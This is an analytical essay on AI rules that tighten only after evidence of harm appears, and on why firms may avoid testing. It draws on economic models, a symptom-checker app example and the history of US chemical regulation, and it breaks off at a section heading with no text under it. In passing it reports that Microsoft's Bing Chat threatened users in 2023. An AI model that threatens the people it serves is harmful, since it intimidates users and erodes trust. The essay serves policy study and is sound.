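# Who gathers the evidence when AI rules tighten only after harm is shown

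## What evidence-triggered rules are and why they can discourage looking

An evidence-triggered rule imposes or tightens restrictions only when a specified kind of evidence of harm or danger appears. The trigger is the finding or event that makes the stricter requirements apply. Until it occurs, a product gets the default, which is how the law treats something nobody has tested, and that often means few restrictions. US law on industrial chemicals has worked partly in this way since the 1970s. Several laws, proposals and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same structure.

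Evidence-triggered rules appeal to legislators because people who disagree about how dangerous a product is can still agree on what should follow if the danger is demonstrated. Makers of harmless products face few burdens in the meantime. But somebody has to do the harm discovery, meaning the testing, monitoring, investigation and research that would reveal the danger. In AI, much of this work falls to developers because, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the leading laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks.

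Suppose a state lets companies sell symptom-checking apps without a licence. If evidence appears that an app wrongly tells more than one in a thousand emergency patients to stay at home, its maker must obtain a licence and have a nurse check every urgent answer, which would cost $40 million a year. One company could find out whether its app exceeds that rate by paying a hospital $2 million to match its chat logs with patients' later records. The company's legal obligations would stay the same if the rate were below the threshold, but it would have to spend the $40 million a year if the rate were above it. So the company doesn't commission the study, and when the legislature reviews the law two years later, it finds no evidence of harm and keeps letting companies sell the apps without a licence. Nobody has lied or hidden anything. Real companies have other reasons to investigate, including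 lawsuits and their staff's consciences, and economists have modelled when those reasons outweigh the incentive not to look.

### What a trigger can rest on

Only harm that has already happened triggers the app law. Evidence of such harm is persuasive, but it comes late, and for the gravest dangers it comes too late to be useful. As the publication Transformer pointed out during California's 2024 debate, ideally nobody will ever have evidence of a real-world AI catastrophe.

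A rule can take effect before anyone is harmed if its trigger is a dangerous capability found by testing. In AI, such a rule is usually an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The trigger in his example is a model that could, by coaching a malicious novice, give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggested reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent, for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that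 cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Nobody can run the ideal test, which would have novices try to build the weapon with and without the model's help. Testers use substitutes, most often chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. They reason that a model that fails the easier questions would also fail the real task. That inference holds only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. A model that seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with better tools, so a half-hearted test tends to give the reassuring result that the capability is absent.

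In a third design, the trigger is a failure to show safety. Restriction is the default and lifts when the developer presents a good enough safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer carries the burden of producing evidence, meaning the duty to supply the facts on which the regulator's decision depends. A firm that gathers no evidence stays restricted, so firms have a reason to look for reassuring facts, but also to stop once they have enough of them.

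The choice between these designs matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI. Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had arrived before such studies ended. A model with such unclear results is unrestricted under a rule that applies only after capability is proven, but restricted under one that applies until safety is proven.

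Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025, although the policy gave it a commercial reason not to find that a threshold had been crossed. In February 2026 it changed part of its plans from hard commitments to public goals, with risk reports published every three to six months. By then, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI thought it better to admit constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has revised the policy again since.

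### Neglect and suppression

Neglect means not looking for harm, as with the app company, or looking too weakly to find any. Suppression means hiding, delaying, altering or stopping work that has found harm or is about to. The best-known histories of corporate science are about suppression. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount that tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, and the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

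Suppressing evidence leaves traces, such as a data set, a memo or an employee who knows. A legislature can therefore respond by requiring reports, penalizing concealment, granting powers to inspect files and protecting people who speak up. These measures do little about neglect, because nobody has gathered the evidence in the first place. To address neglect, a legislature needs to require testing to a stated standard, have somebody else do the testing, or set a default that puts those who don't find out at a disadvantage.

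The two sets of remedies can also conflict. A drafter with the tobacco story in mind may write a law that punishes firms for withholding bad findings but doesn't require them to investigate. Such a law makes each investigation riskier to start, so the safest course for a firm is to know less.

### Chemicals, medicines and pollution

Three older fields have long experience with these problems. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which Congress amended in 2016, governs industrial chemicals. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demand tests and restrict substances, and it requires a company that obtains information suggesting a substantial risk to send the agency a substantial-risk report. The law has also long allowed untested products to stay on sale.

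Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, mainly after they reach the market. Trials before approval enrol too few people to reveal rare harms, so regulators gather reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers and search them for patterns.

Pollution monitoring means measuring what factories, power stations and vehicles release. Companies often take the measurements themselves or pay a laboratory to do it, and regulators use the figures to decide whether those companies have broken their limits.

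### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

The argument over waiting for evidence before regulating AI came to a head in September 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made the academic case for caution in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that scientific understanding of AI risk is limited, and that major legislation passed without a clear view of the risks may do more harm than good. "Highly committal" policy should therefore meet a high standard of evidence, specifically evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. A fair example of regulation made without enough knowledge is the computing-power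 thresholds in US and European rules, which they said had no solid evidence behind them. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. The publication Transformer pointed out that this was close to an if-then commitment, and argued that anyone sincere about evidence-based regulation ought to name concrete triggers.

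Five days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied stringent standards to even basic uses of a large system. He wrote that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Newsom was not simply in favor of waiting, since he also wrote in his message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public.

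Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wanted evidence to be gathered in the meantime, through transparency requirements, laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities and reporting of harmful events after release. Their paper left open who would have to do this work and what would compel them to do it.

Two of its signatories have since emphasised a different approach. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They favour institutional reform and social resilience, and they want more evidence about AI's progress and impacts, some of which they plan to gather themselves. They do not argue for holding back rules until harm appears, but their view lends some support to waiting, because regulators have time to observe effects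 that emerge only as fast as organisations change. This reasoning applies better to changes in the labour market than to a cyberattack, which can succeed before any institution has adapted.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the fullest reply to the 2024 position. Its central claim is that requiring too much evidence before acting can make the missing evidence harder to get, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so blatant bias in a model gets attention while subtler bias persists. A clean record can also mislead, and the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. The companies that regulation would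 affect also do or fund much of the research.

These points show that "no evidence of harm" means little until one knows who looked and how hard, though they do not show that any particular AI danger is real.

### Rules that restrict and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues then draw a distinction that is more useful to people drafting rules than the dispute over evidence itself. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it and in practice mostly require them to produce information. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but for a process rule, they argue, it is a reason to adopt it sooner.

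They list 15 evidence-seeking measures. Some build capacity, for example by creating a government institute to study AI risks. Nine are duties to register or document things such as internal risk assessments, independent third-party assessments, monitoring after release and computing power used. Others include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power for courts to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers.

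The paper's count of which governments had adopted which measures dates from February 2025. The European Union had enacted nine in full and five in part. China and South Korea had each enacted three in full. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had only the government institute, and Brazil had only proposals. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessment, and none gave courts the power of comparison. Laws have changed since, above all in the United States, where California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

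Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 measures would overburden developers by arguing that paperwork is far less burdensome than restriction, and that the big developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This mostly holds for large firms. When Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, it gave up some hard commitments on safeguards and took on more documentation, which suggests it found the commitments harder to bear. The argument is weaker for evidence that goes beyond paperwork, since a laboratory trial that outlasts the model it concerns is a serious expense. It is also weaker for small firms. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that shifting the burden of proof onto providers may raise the cost of entry and strengthen well-resourced incumbents. Most of the 15 measures demand less than that, but the warning will apply if drafters move from requiring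 developers to document their tests to requiring them to prove their systems safe.

The other objection is that information gathered today will be used to justify restrictions and lawsuits tomorrow. Casper and colleagues grant that this can happen, but reply that it would be because the facts persuaded the people who decide, and that a democratic society should not need protection from facts about what it consumes. This is a convincing reason for a legislature to pass process rules, but it doesn't establish how firms will behave under them, because Casper and colleagues concede the possibility that discourages firms from looking. A firm that expects its own risk assessment to become the case for restricting it will comply with the duty to assess, but may do as little as the wording allows. Casper and colleagues recognize this incentive, noting that without documentation duties and outside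 scrutiny, companies have reason to avoid putting dangers in writing, as lawyers commonly advise.

Much then depends on what triggers the process duties. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when obligations grow with assessed risk, firms have an incentive to reduce their formal exposure rather than their actual impact, for instance by moving functions to another organisation or country. The 15 measures partly avoid this because none of them depends on a prior finding of danger. A developer above a size or cost threshold would have to assess and report regardless of what it expected to find. Such thresholds track risk poorly, as Newsom complained, but a firm cannot escape them by declining to investigate.

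### Evidence before any harm

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, the first-named author of the 2024 paper, was one of its two lead writers. The report takes no position on any particular bill. Besides observed harm, it counts as evidence comparison with historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The writers note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

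Unlike the physics of a bomb, though, the science of testing AI models is not settled, as the same writers acknowledge. They describe the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of human control as growing but partial, and say experts read it so differently that some expect harm on the scale of whole societies within months and others not for decades. They therefore recommend policies that generate evidence: public disclosure by developers, access and legal protection for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful events.

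If a rule accepts predictive evidence, restrictions can take effect before anyone is hurt, which for catastrophic risks is the only useful time. It also means a firm may regret more of its findings. A worrying internal simulation has no legal effect if only injuries trigger the rule, but it can trigger restrictions once simulations and adversarial tests count as evidence, and the firm decides whether to run them.

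## Working out when a firm gains by not looking

Whether a firm runs such a test depends a good deal on what it expects each choice to cost. For the company with the symptom-checking app, the hospital study costs $2 million, and a year of restrictions costs $40 million if somebody shows that the app is harmful. Suppose the company puts the chance that the app is harmful at 30 percent, and that if outsiders expose the harm late, it must also pay $60 million in damages, for a total of $100 million.

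If the company tests and reports what it finds, it pays 2 for certain and has a 30 percent chance of paying another 40. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14. If it doesn't test, it pays 100, but only if the app is harmful and outsiders find out. Outsiders find a harmful app 20 percent of the time, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. The company therefore expects to save 8 by not testing.

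Paying for the study wouldn't persuade the firm to run it, because even a free test leaves an expected cost of 12. Higher damages would, but they would have to rise from 60 to more than 193, and no company can pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the developers of the most advanced AI models would be.

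The outsiders' chance of finding the harm matters most. Once it passes about 47 percent, not testing costs more than 14, so the company tests. In AI, outsiders would struggle to reach that figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal evaluations.

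### Adding concealment

The company could also test and keep a bad result to itself. A study leaves behind files and people who remember it, so suppose outsiders expose a hidden result 30 percent of the time instead of 20. Hiding the result then costs 2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 11, less than reporting it would cost.

A legislature worried about cover-ups can add a penalty for hiding. A penalty above about 33 makes hiding more expensive than reporting. But a company that never tested has nothing to hide, so not testing still costs 6 and remains the cheapest choice.

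A burden of 10 on every untested app, perhaps a fee or a cap on sales, raises the cost of not testing to 16. With this burden alone, the company does better to test, hide any bad result and present the app as clean, which costs 11. With both the burden and the penalty, which is 40 in the table, the company tests and reports.

| Rule in force | Don't test | Test and report | Test and hide |
|---|---|---|---|
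| Restrictions and damages only | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Plus a penalty of 40 for hiding | 6 | 14 | 14.6 |
| Plus a burden of 10 on untested apps | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Plus both | 16 | 14 | 14.6 |

### What the example takes for granted

The company in the example knows the odds, cares only about average cost, gains nothing from a good result and can't do anything about a bad one. The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose early discovery lets the company repair the app for 5 and avoid the restrictions. Testing then costs an average of 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5, less than the 6 for not testing, so the company tests without prompting. It would do so for any repair costing less than about 13. But if the law imposes a year of restrictions after a bad finding even when the company repairs the app, testing and repairing costs an average of 15.5, and the company again chooses not to test.

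The example also assumes that a company either tests or doesn't. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways an AI developer can test badly, such as putting minimal effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or skipping the relevant tests. Suppose the app company can buy a feeble study for 1 that misses four harmful apps in five and still lifts the burden on untested products. The company's expected cost is 8.2, made up of 1 for the study, 2.4 for restrictions if the study finds harm, and 4.8 for harm that the study misses and outsiders later expose. That is well below the 14 for an honest test, so the burden works only if the law also defines what counts as a test.

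Even an honestly run test makes mistakes, and firms can exploit them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* considers a regulator that knows how often its test wrongly passes a bad model. If a pass is worth enough, providers have reason to submit many borderline or bad models in the hope that some pass by luck. With a 5 percent chance of a wrong pass, a prize of 100 and a cost of 2 per attempt, the provider gains 3 per attempt on average. A much stricter test deters this, but it also fails so many good models that their makers may not find it worth applying.

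### Why outsiders seldom find slow harms

The 20 percent in the example was invented. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that the real chance is low for toxic products whose effects take years to appear, and that American courts help to keep it low. Someone who develops cancer decades after an exposure must produce scientific research linking the illness to the product before suing. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and victims and government programmes are unlikely to do it. A manufacturer can therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research, and any research it does may give evidence to the lawyers who sue it. Even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect a company in court.

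Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. She took this as confirmation that manufacturers were choosing ignorance, which she blamed only partly on the liability rules. The figure fits her account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which tests cost money and few buyers ask for them.

She also distinguished missing evidence that research could supply from evidence it can't. A laboratory would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. No change in incentives will get a firm to run that experiment. She objected that courts make the victim responsible for both kinds of missing evidence, including the results of basic tests the manufacturer could have run.

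In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) extended the argument from courts to environmental regulation and called the result an "ignorance equilibrium". Most firms have no duty to find out what their pollution does. If they do find out and tell the regulator, they can expect fines and tighter restrictions. The EPA must gather a good deal of information before it may regulate or enforce. So firms have no reason to investigate, and the agency lacks the information it needs to act.

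Wagner added that firms spend money to discredit other people's research. The app company has a reason to do this too. If it could halve the outsiders' chance of success by spending 1 to cast doubt on their findings, its expected cost from not testing would fall from 6 to 4.

She bases her case on her reading of statutes and the historical record, and on the assumption that firms act in their own interest. She explains why ignorance can persist but not how large a fine or burden would end it, a question economists have studied.

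### Liability when looking leaves a trail

The standard economic remedy is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In 1992 Steven Shavell modelled firms that could pay to learn about a risk before deciding what precautions to take. He found that strict liability gave them the right incentive to learn, because they would pay for all the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) pointed out in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that investigating does not raise a firm's chance of being sued in that model. If the app's harm always came to light, not testing would cost the company 30, so it would choose to spend 14 instead.

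Jennifer Arlen dropped that assumption in a 1994 article on crimes by employees. A company liable for those crimes can deter some of them by monitoring its staff, but monitoring also makes prosecutors more likely to learn of the rest. If the exposure outweighs the deterrence, a heavier fine gives the company a reason to monitor less. Arlen proposed setting the fine according to how much the company had monitored. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman compared strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it runs a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing.

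Pfaff and Sanchirico applied similar reasoning to firms that check their own pollution. They had in mind the case of the Coors Brewing Company, which did a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

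In the model, a firm can't repair a fault until it has investigated, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to find any fault the firm leaves unrepaired. Suppose the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding the fault if the firm investigates and 15 percent if it doesn't, and the fault causes harm worth 30. To make an informed firm repair every fault that costs less than 30 to repair, the regulator must set the fine at 100, since 30 percent of 100 is 30. But a firm that stays ignorant then faces an expected fine of only 15. If the repair costs 20, society would gain 10 from it, but the firm would be paying 20 to avoid an expected fine of 15. If the repair costs more than 30, it isn't worth making, and investigating only doubles the firm's expected fine.

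A negligence rule penalises a firm only for skipping a worthwhile repair, so the firm avoids that extra fine for faults not worth repairing. The rule doesn't help when the repair is worthwhile, because the firm still pays 15 if it doesn't know about the fault and 20 if it does.

A regulator can set fines so that a firm doesn't lower its expected fine by not looking. If it charges 100 when the firm investigated and 200 when it didn't, the expected fine is 30 either way. But a regulator can seldom see how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed substitutes that it can see.

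The regulator can base the fine partly on how it found the violation. Suppose a revealing document exposes 70 percent of the firms it catches that investigated, and 20 percent of those that did not. The regulator can then set a lower fine when it finds such a document and a much higher one when it doesn't. Pfaff and Sanchirico give these fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but by their own percentages the lower fine should be one and a third times the harm. With that correction, the expected fine equals the harm whether or not the firm has investigated. A firm therefore pays less when its own files reveal the violation, which is odd but correct.

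Another substitute is a lower fine for firms that disclose. It works only if the reports are honest, and Pfaff and Sanchirico worried that a firm might confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. They also suggested an extra fine for harm that the firm would have repaired had it known, which is close to liability for deliberate ignorance. Each scheme requires the regulator to estimate how much an investigation raises the chance of detection. They noted that firms that complain about this effect could supply some of the figures.

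There is some evidence that firms respond to such protection. Guerrero and Innes compared American states from 1989 to 2003, when many passed laws to encourage self-audits. Some of these laws kept audit documents out of court, and some waived penalties for violations that firms reported. Toxic pollution tended to fall where the protection was limited and to rise where immunity was sweeping. Guerrero and Innes attributed the rise to firms having less reason to prevent pollution. The EPA's policy of forgiving fines attracted many reports, but Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002) that most concerned paperwork.

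### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

In the app example, the penalty for hiding did no damage because the company wasn't going to test anyway. Such a penalty can do damage when a good result is worth something. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled firms that don't know how harmful their products are and can find out at a cost that varies from firm to firm. In their model, customers can't see the risk or tell whether the firm knows it.

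If disclosure is voluntary and firms aren't liable for harm, a firm that tests publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Customers treat silence as a bad sign but not as proof, since some silent firms never tested, so a firm with a bad result can pass for an untested one. Compulsory disclosure makes testing less valuable because firms can no longer withhold bad results. It also makes not testing less damaging, because customers can now conclude that a silent firm doesn't know its risk, and they assume an average risk instead of a worse one. For both reasons, fewer firms test.

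The app company behaves the same way once customers care. Suppose it could earn an extra 10 by advertising a pass. It has a 70 percent chance of passing, so a test brings in 7 on average. The expected cost of testing and hiding a failure falls from 11 to 4, and that of testing and reporting falls from 14 to 7, while not testing still costs 6. Without a penalty for hiding, the company tests, advertises a pass and hides a failure. With a penalty of 40, testing and hiding costs 7.6, so the company goes back to not testing. Customers then no longer learn when the app is safe, and they still don't learn when it is harmful.

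Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can leave society better off, depending on how much extra good news voluntary disclosure brings out and how much bad news it lets firms withhold. They also noted that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. Existing American test rules fall well short of perfect control. For example, bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for how toxic the smoke is.

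Strict liability removes the difference between the two systems. Customers who know they will be compensated for any harm have no reason to care about the risk, so disclosure doesn't affect sales. The firm still wants to know the risk because it must set a price that covers its liability. Under negligence the difference returns, because firms take the care the law requires and then owe nothing.

The result for strict liability depends on victims collecting damages and being customers. It would not hold where outsiders trace only a fifth of the harm to its source, or where a criminal uses an AI model to attack people who never bought it.

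### Regulators who can act without proof

In these models, penalties stay fixed while the firm decides. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, let the regulator make choices too, and AI is one of their motivating cases. Their firm divides limited resources between finishing a product and investigating its harm, so investigating more lowers the chance of having a product to sell. The regulator cares more about consumers than about profits and can act only after launch. It can investigate, and it can fine the firm or ban the product once somebody has proved harm. The law may also let it ban a product without proof.

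When the expected harm is smaller than the benefit to consumers, no combination of fines, budgets and bans makes the firm investigate. The regulator would leave an unproven product on sale, so a finding gains the firm nothing and may lead to a fine. When the expected harm is larger, the regulator would want to ban the unproven product. If the law allows such a ban, the firm has a reason to investigate, because evidence that the harm is tolerable can keep the product on sale.

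That reason to look disappears if the fine for proven harm takes all the profit, because the firm then earns nothing whether or not the regulator bans the product. It weakens if the regulator is so well funded that the firm can wait for an official investigation. A legislature might therefore reduce the firm's own efforts to look if it adds heavy fines and well-funded inspectors to show that it is serious. Figueroa and colleagues found that any set of rules that leads the regulator to make the best decisions also leads the firm not to look.

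Their numerical example shows when it is worth accepting worse regulatory decisions to get the firm to investigate. The product is worth 2 to society, half of it to consumers. At expected harms between 1.22 and 1.49, an all-powerful planner would have the firm spend 34 to 40 percent of its resources on investigating. Under the best achievable rules it spends nothing, because getting it to investigate would distort regulatory decisions too much. At 1.65 and above, the best rules include the power to ban without proof, and the firm spends 38 to 46 percent. But if a firm can sell nothing without evidence, as under a strict approval system, it spends more on investigating than is best for society.

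Competition makes each firm investigate less, because a rival can use that time to get ahead. In another of the paper's examples, a firm without rivals spends 47.5 percent of its resources on investigation. Two firms racing for the same market spend nothing on it when a small lead in development almost decides who wins. When luck matters more, each spends about 29 percent, and the chance that at least one of them uncovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single firm.

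The model assumes that whatever the firm finds becomes public, so it covers firms that don't look but not firms that hide what they find. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledged that letting firms hide results could either weaken or strengthen their reason to look. They had in mind products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos. But AI developers can often retrain a system or restrict its answers, and an easy fix gives a firm a reason to look even when the expected harm is small.

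In *Regulation with experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) studied an activity whose effects emerge over time. A firm first runs costly experiments and decides whether to go ahead. It learns more once the activity is under way, and may have to withdraw it if enough bad news arrives. Where the activity would bring large benefits to others, Henry and colleagues would remove liability, because it discourages firms from pursuing such activities. Where those benefits are small, they would use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. Whenever the law requires approval, they want the standard to be lenient. A stricter standard makes the firm pay for more experiments before it earns anything, so a drafter who sets it too high may get fewer experiments.

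A developer may also fail to test because it honestly thinks its AI system is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic about harm than society is and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. The developer can release a system to everyone at once or try it first on a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to reveal something about the harm. Taxes on harm don't reliably produce the right amount of testing, because the developer responds to the harm it expects, which the regulator doesn't know.

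The app example gives the same result. If outsiders find harm 60 percent of the time, a company that puts the chance of harm at 30 percent expects to pay 18 if it doesn't test and 14 if it does, so it tests. A company that puts the chance at 5 percent expects to pay 3 if it doesn't test and 4 if it does, so it doesn't test.

Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator decide directly whether to allow release or order a limited trial. After a trial, it would use the results to permit wider release or withdraw the system. This avoids the problem of the developer's optimism, but in their model a successful trial produces a public signal. A real regulator would also have to make sure it saw the results.

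The obligation can also fall on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the creator of a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final products less safe than they would be with no rule, because the creator invests less and relies on the specialists to reach the minimum. The model is about safety investment in general, but a creator could neglect testing for the same reason if only the specialists had to test.

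### When firms do look

Wagner's account of why firms gain from ignorance excludes harms that appear immediately after exposure and very rare "signature" harms that point to one particular substance. A victim can establish the cause of either kind without a large research programme. If the app's harm were of either kind, outsiders would find it well over 47 percent of the time, and the company would test. An AI agent deleting a customer's files fits this exclusion, but a chatbot slightly worsening depression in some of its users does not, because depression has many causes and nobody can tell which cases the chatbot made worse.

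Firms have more reason to test when customers will pay more for a product that has passed. In the app example, the company would test and report if a pass were worth more than about 11, even with the penalty for hiding in force. Customers can also give a firm a reason to publish bad news. Polinsky and Shavell point out that some harm depends on how people use a product, as with a car that tends to skid in snow. A strictly liable firm may want to warn its customers so that they drive slowly and it pays for fewer injuries. Customers have much less influence when the harm falls on somebody else.

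An insurer could refuse to cover an untested product or charge more for it, which would work like the burden of 10. But insurance can also discourage testing. A firm that doesn't know its own risk pays the premium for an average one, and may have to pay more if it learns that its risk is high. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015) found that when insurance is available, information about its own risk can have negative value for a firm under both strict liability and negligence. AI firms may not be able to get such insurance, since Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

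Reputation and conscience can also lead a firm to test. For the app company, they would have to be worth more than 8, the amount it saves by not testing. Some AI developers act as if they were worth more than that. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 although the evidence was unclear, and in April 2026 it gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe that release as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that firms would hold back a product for this reason.

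Staff who care about harm press for tests and make a bad result harder to hide. A management that wants to avoid trouble may therefore prefer not to hire them, or may give them too few resources to do the work. Figueroa and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, didn't provide them, and later disbanded the team. They also cite a 2024 finding by Ahmed and colleagues that nearly 90 percent of AI companies do no research on responsible AI.

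## Deciding what happens when nobody has tested

A firm can often save money by not looking for harm, so a drafter first has to decide how the law treats untested products. If they stay on sale, the people they may hurt bear the risk, and a regulator has to build a case before it can help them. Keeping them off the market means that the firm loses sales and customers go without something that may be harmless. For most industrial chemicals, the US Congress chose to leave untested products on sale, and there is now a fifty-year record of the results.

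### What EPA had to prove before it could order a test

About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews under TSCA in 1979, and the act let them stay on the market. Section 4 allowed the agency to make companies test them, but only through a formal rule and only after EPA had made certain findings. John Stephenson, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described these findings to a House subcommittee in *Options for Enhancing the Effectiveness of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2009). EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or both that companies made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had, or might have,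 substantial exposure to it.

The risk finding is close to circular. An agency needs some evidence of toxicity to show that a chemical may be dangerous, but it wants the test because it has little or none. It can't begin unless somebody else has already raised a suspicion. The exposure finding avoids this problem because a chemical can qualify without anybody suspecting it of being dangerous. But EPA then needed figures on production and exposure, many of which companies held. Officials told the GAO that they often faced two rounds of rulemaking, one to collect companies' existing information and another to order the tests. A single rule could take 2 to 10 years and cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars.

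*Actions Are Needed to Improve the Effectiveness of EPA's Chemical Review Program* (Stephenson, 2006) reports that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Industry representatives told the GAO that the law was adequate because EPA could demand the data companies already had and then decide whether it needed more. The law did allow this, but it was the slow process the officials were complaining about, and asking for existing data yields nothing when nobody has run the test.

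EPA also had trouble interpreting the files it did have, because companies had to report signs of substantial risk but generally didn't have to submit tests showing that a chemical was not toxic. The agency therefore couldn't easily tell whether a chemical had passed its tests or had never been tested.

In 1998 EPA started a voluntary program, the High Production Volume Challenge. It invited companies to sponsor about 2,800 chemicals, each made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, and to supply a minimum set of data on each. Sponsors could gather old studies, estimate properties with models or run new tests. Companies declined to sponsor more than 200 of the chemicals. EPA officials said that compulsion was the only practical way to get data on those, which meant EPA again had to make the findings required by section 4.

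Even good data seldom led to restrictions. To limit an existing chemical, EPA had to show an unreasonable risk with "substantial evidence" that would hold up in court. It spent ten years on a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, and a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. Between 1976 and 2009 the agency restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. A manufacturer with an untested product could reasonably expect to keep selling it whatever EPA suspected, so it gained little from reassuring evidence. Figueroa and colleagues' model predicts neglect under these conditions.

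The default was slightly different for new chemicals. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to produce any. According to Stephenson, 85 percent of the notices contained no health or safety tests, which could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When data were missing, EPA compared the new molecule with similar ones whose toxicity it knew, a method that is not always accurate. Yet by 2006 its reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. EPA probably did more about new chemicals than existing ones partly because the law let it restrict a new chemical when there was too little information about it. Changing a company's plans is probably also easier than closing a working factory.

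### What changed in 2016, and what industry says about it

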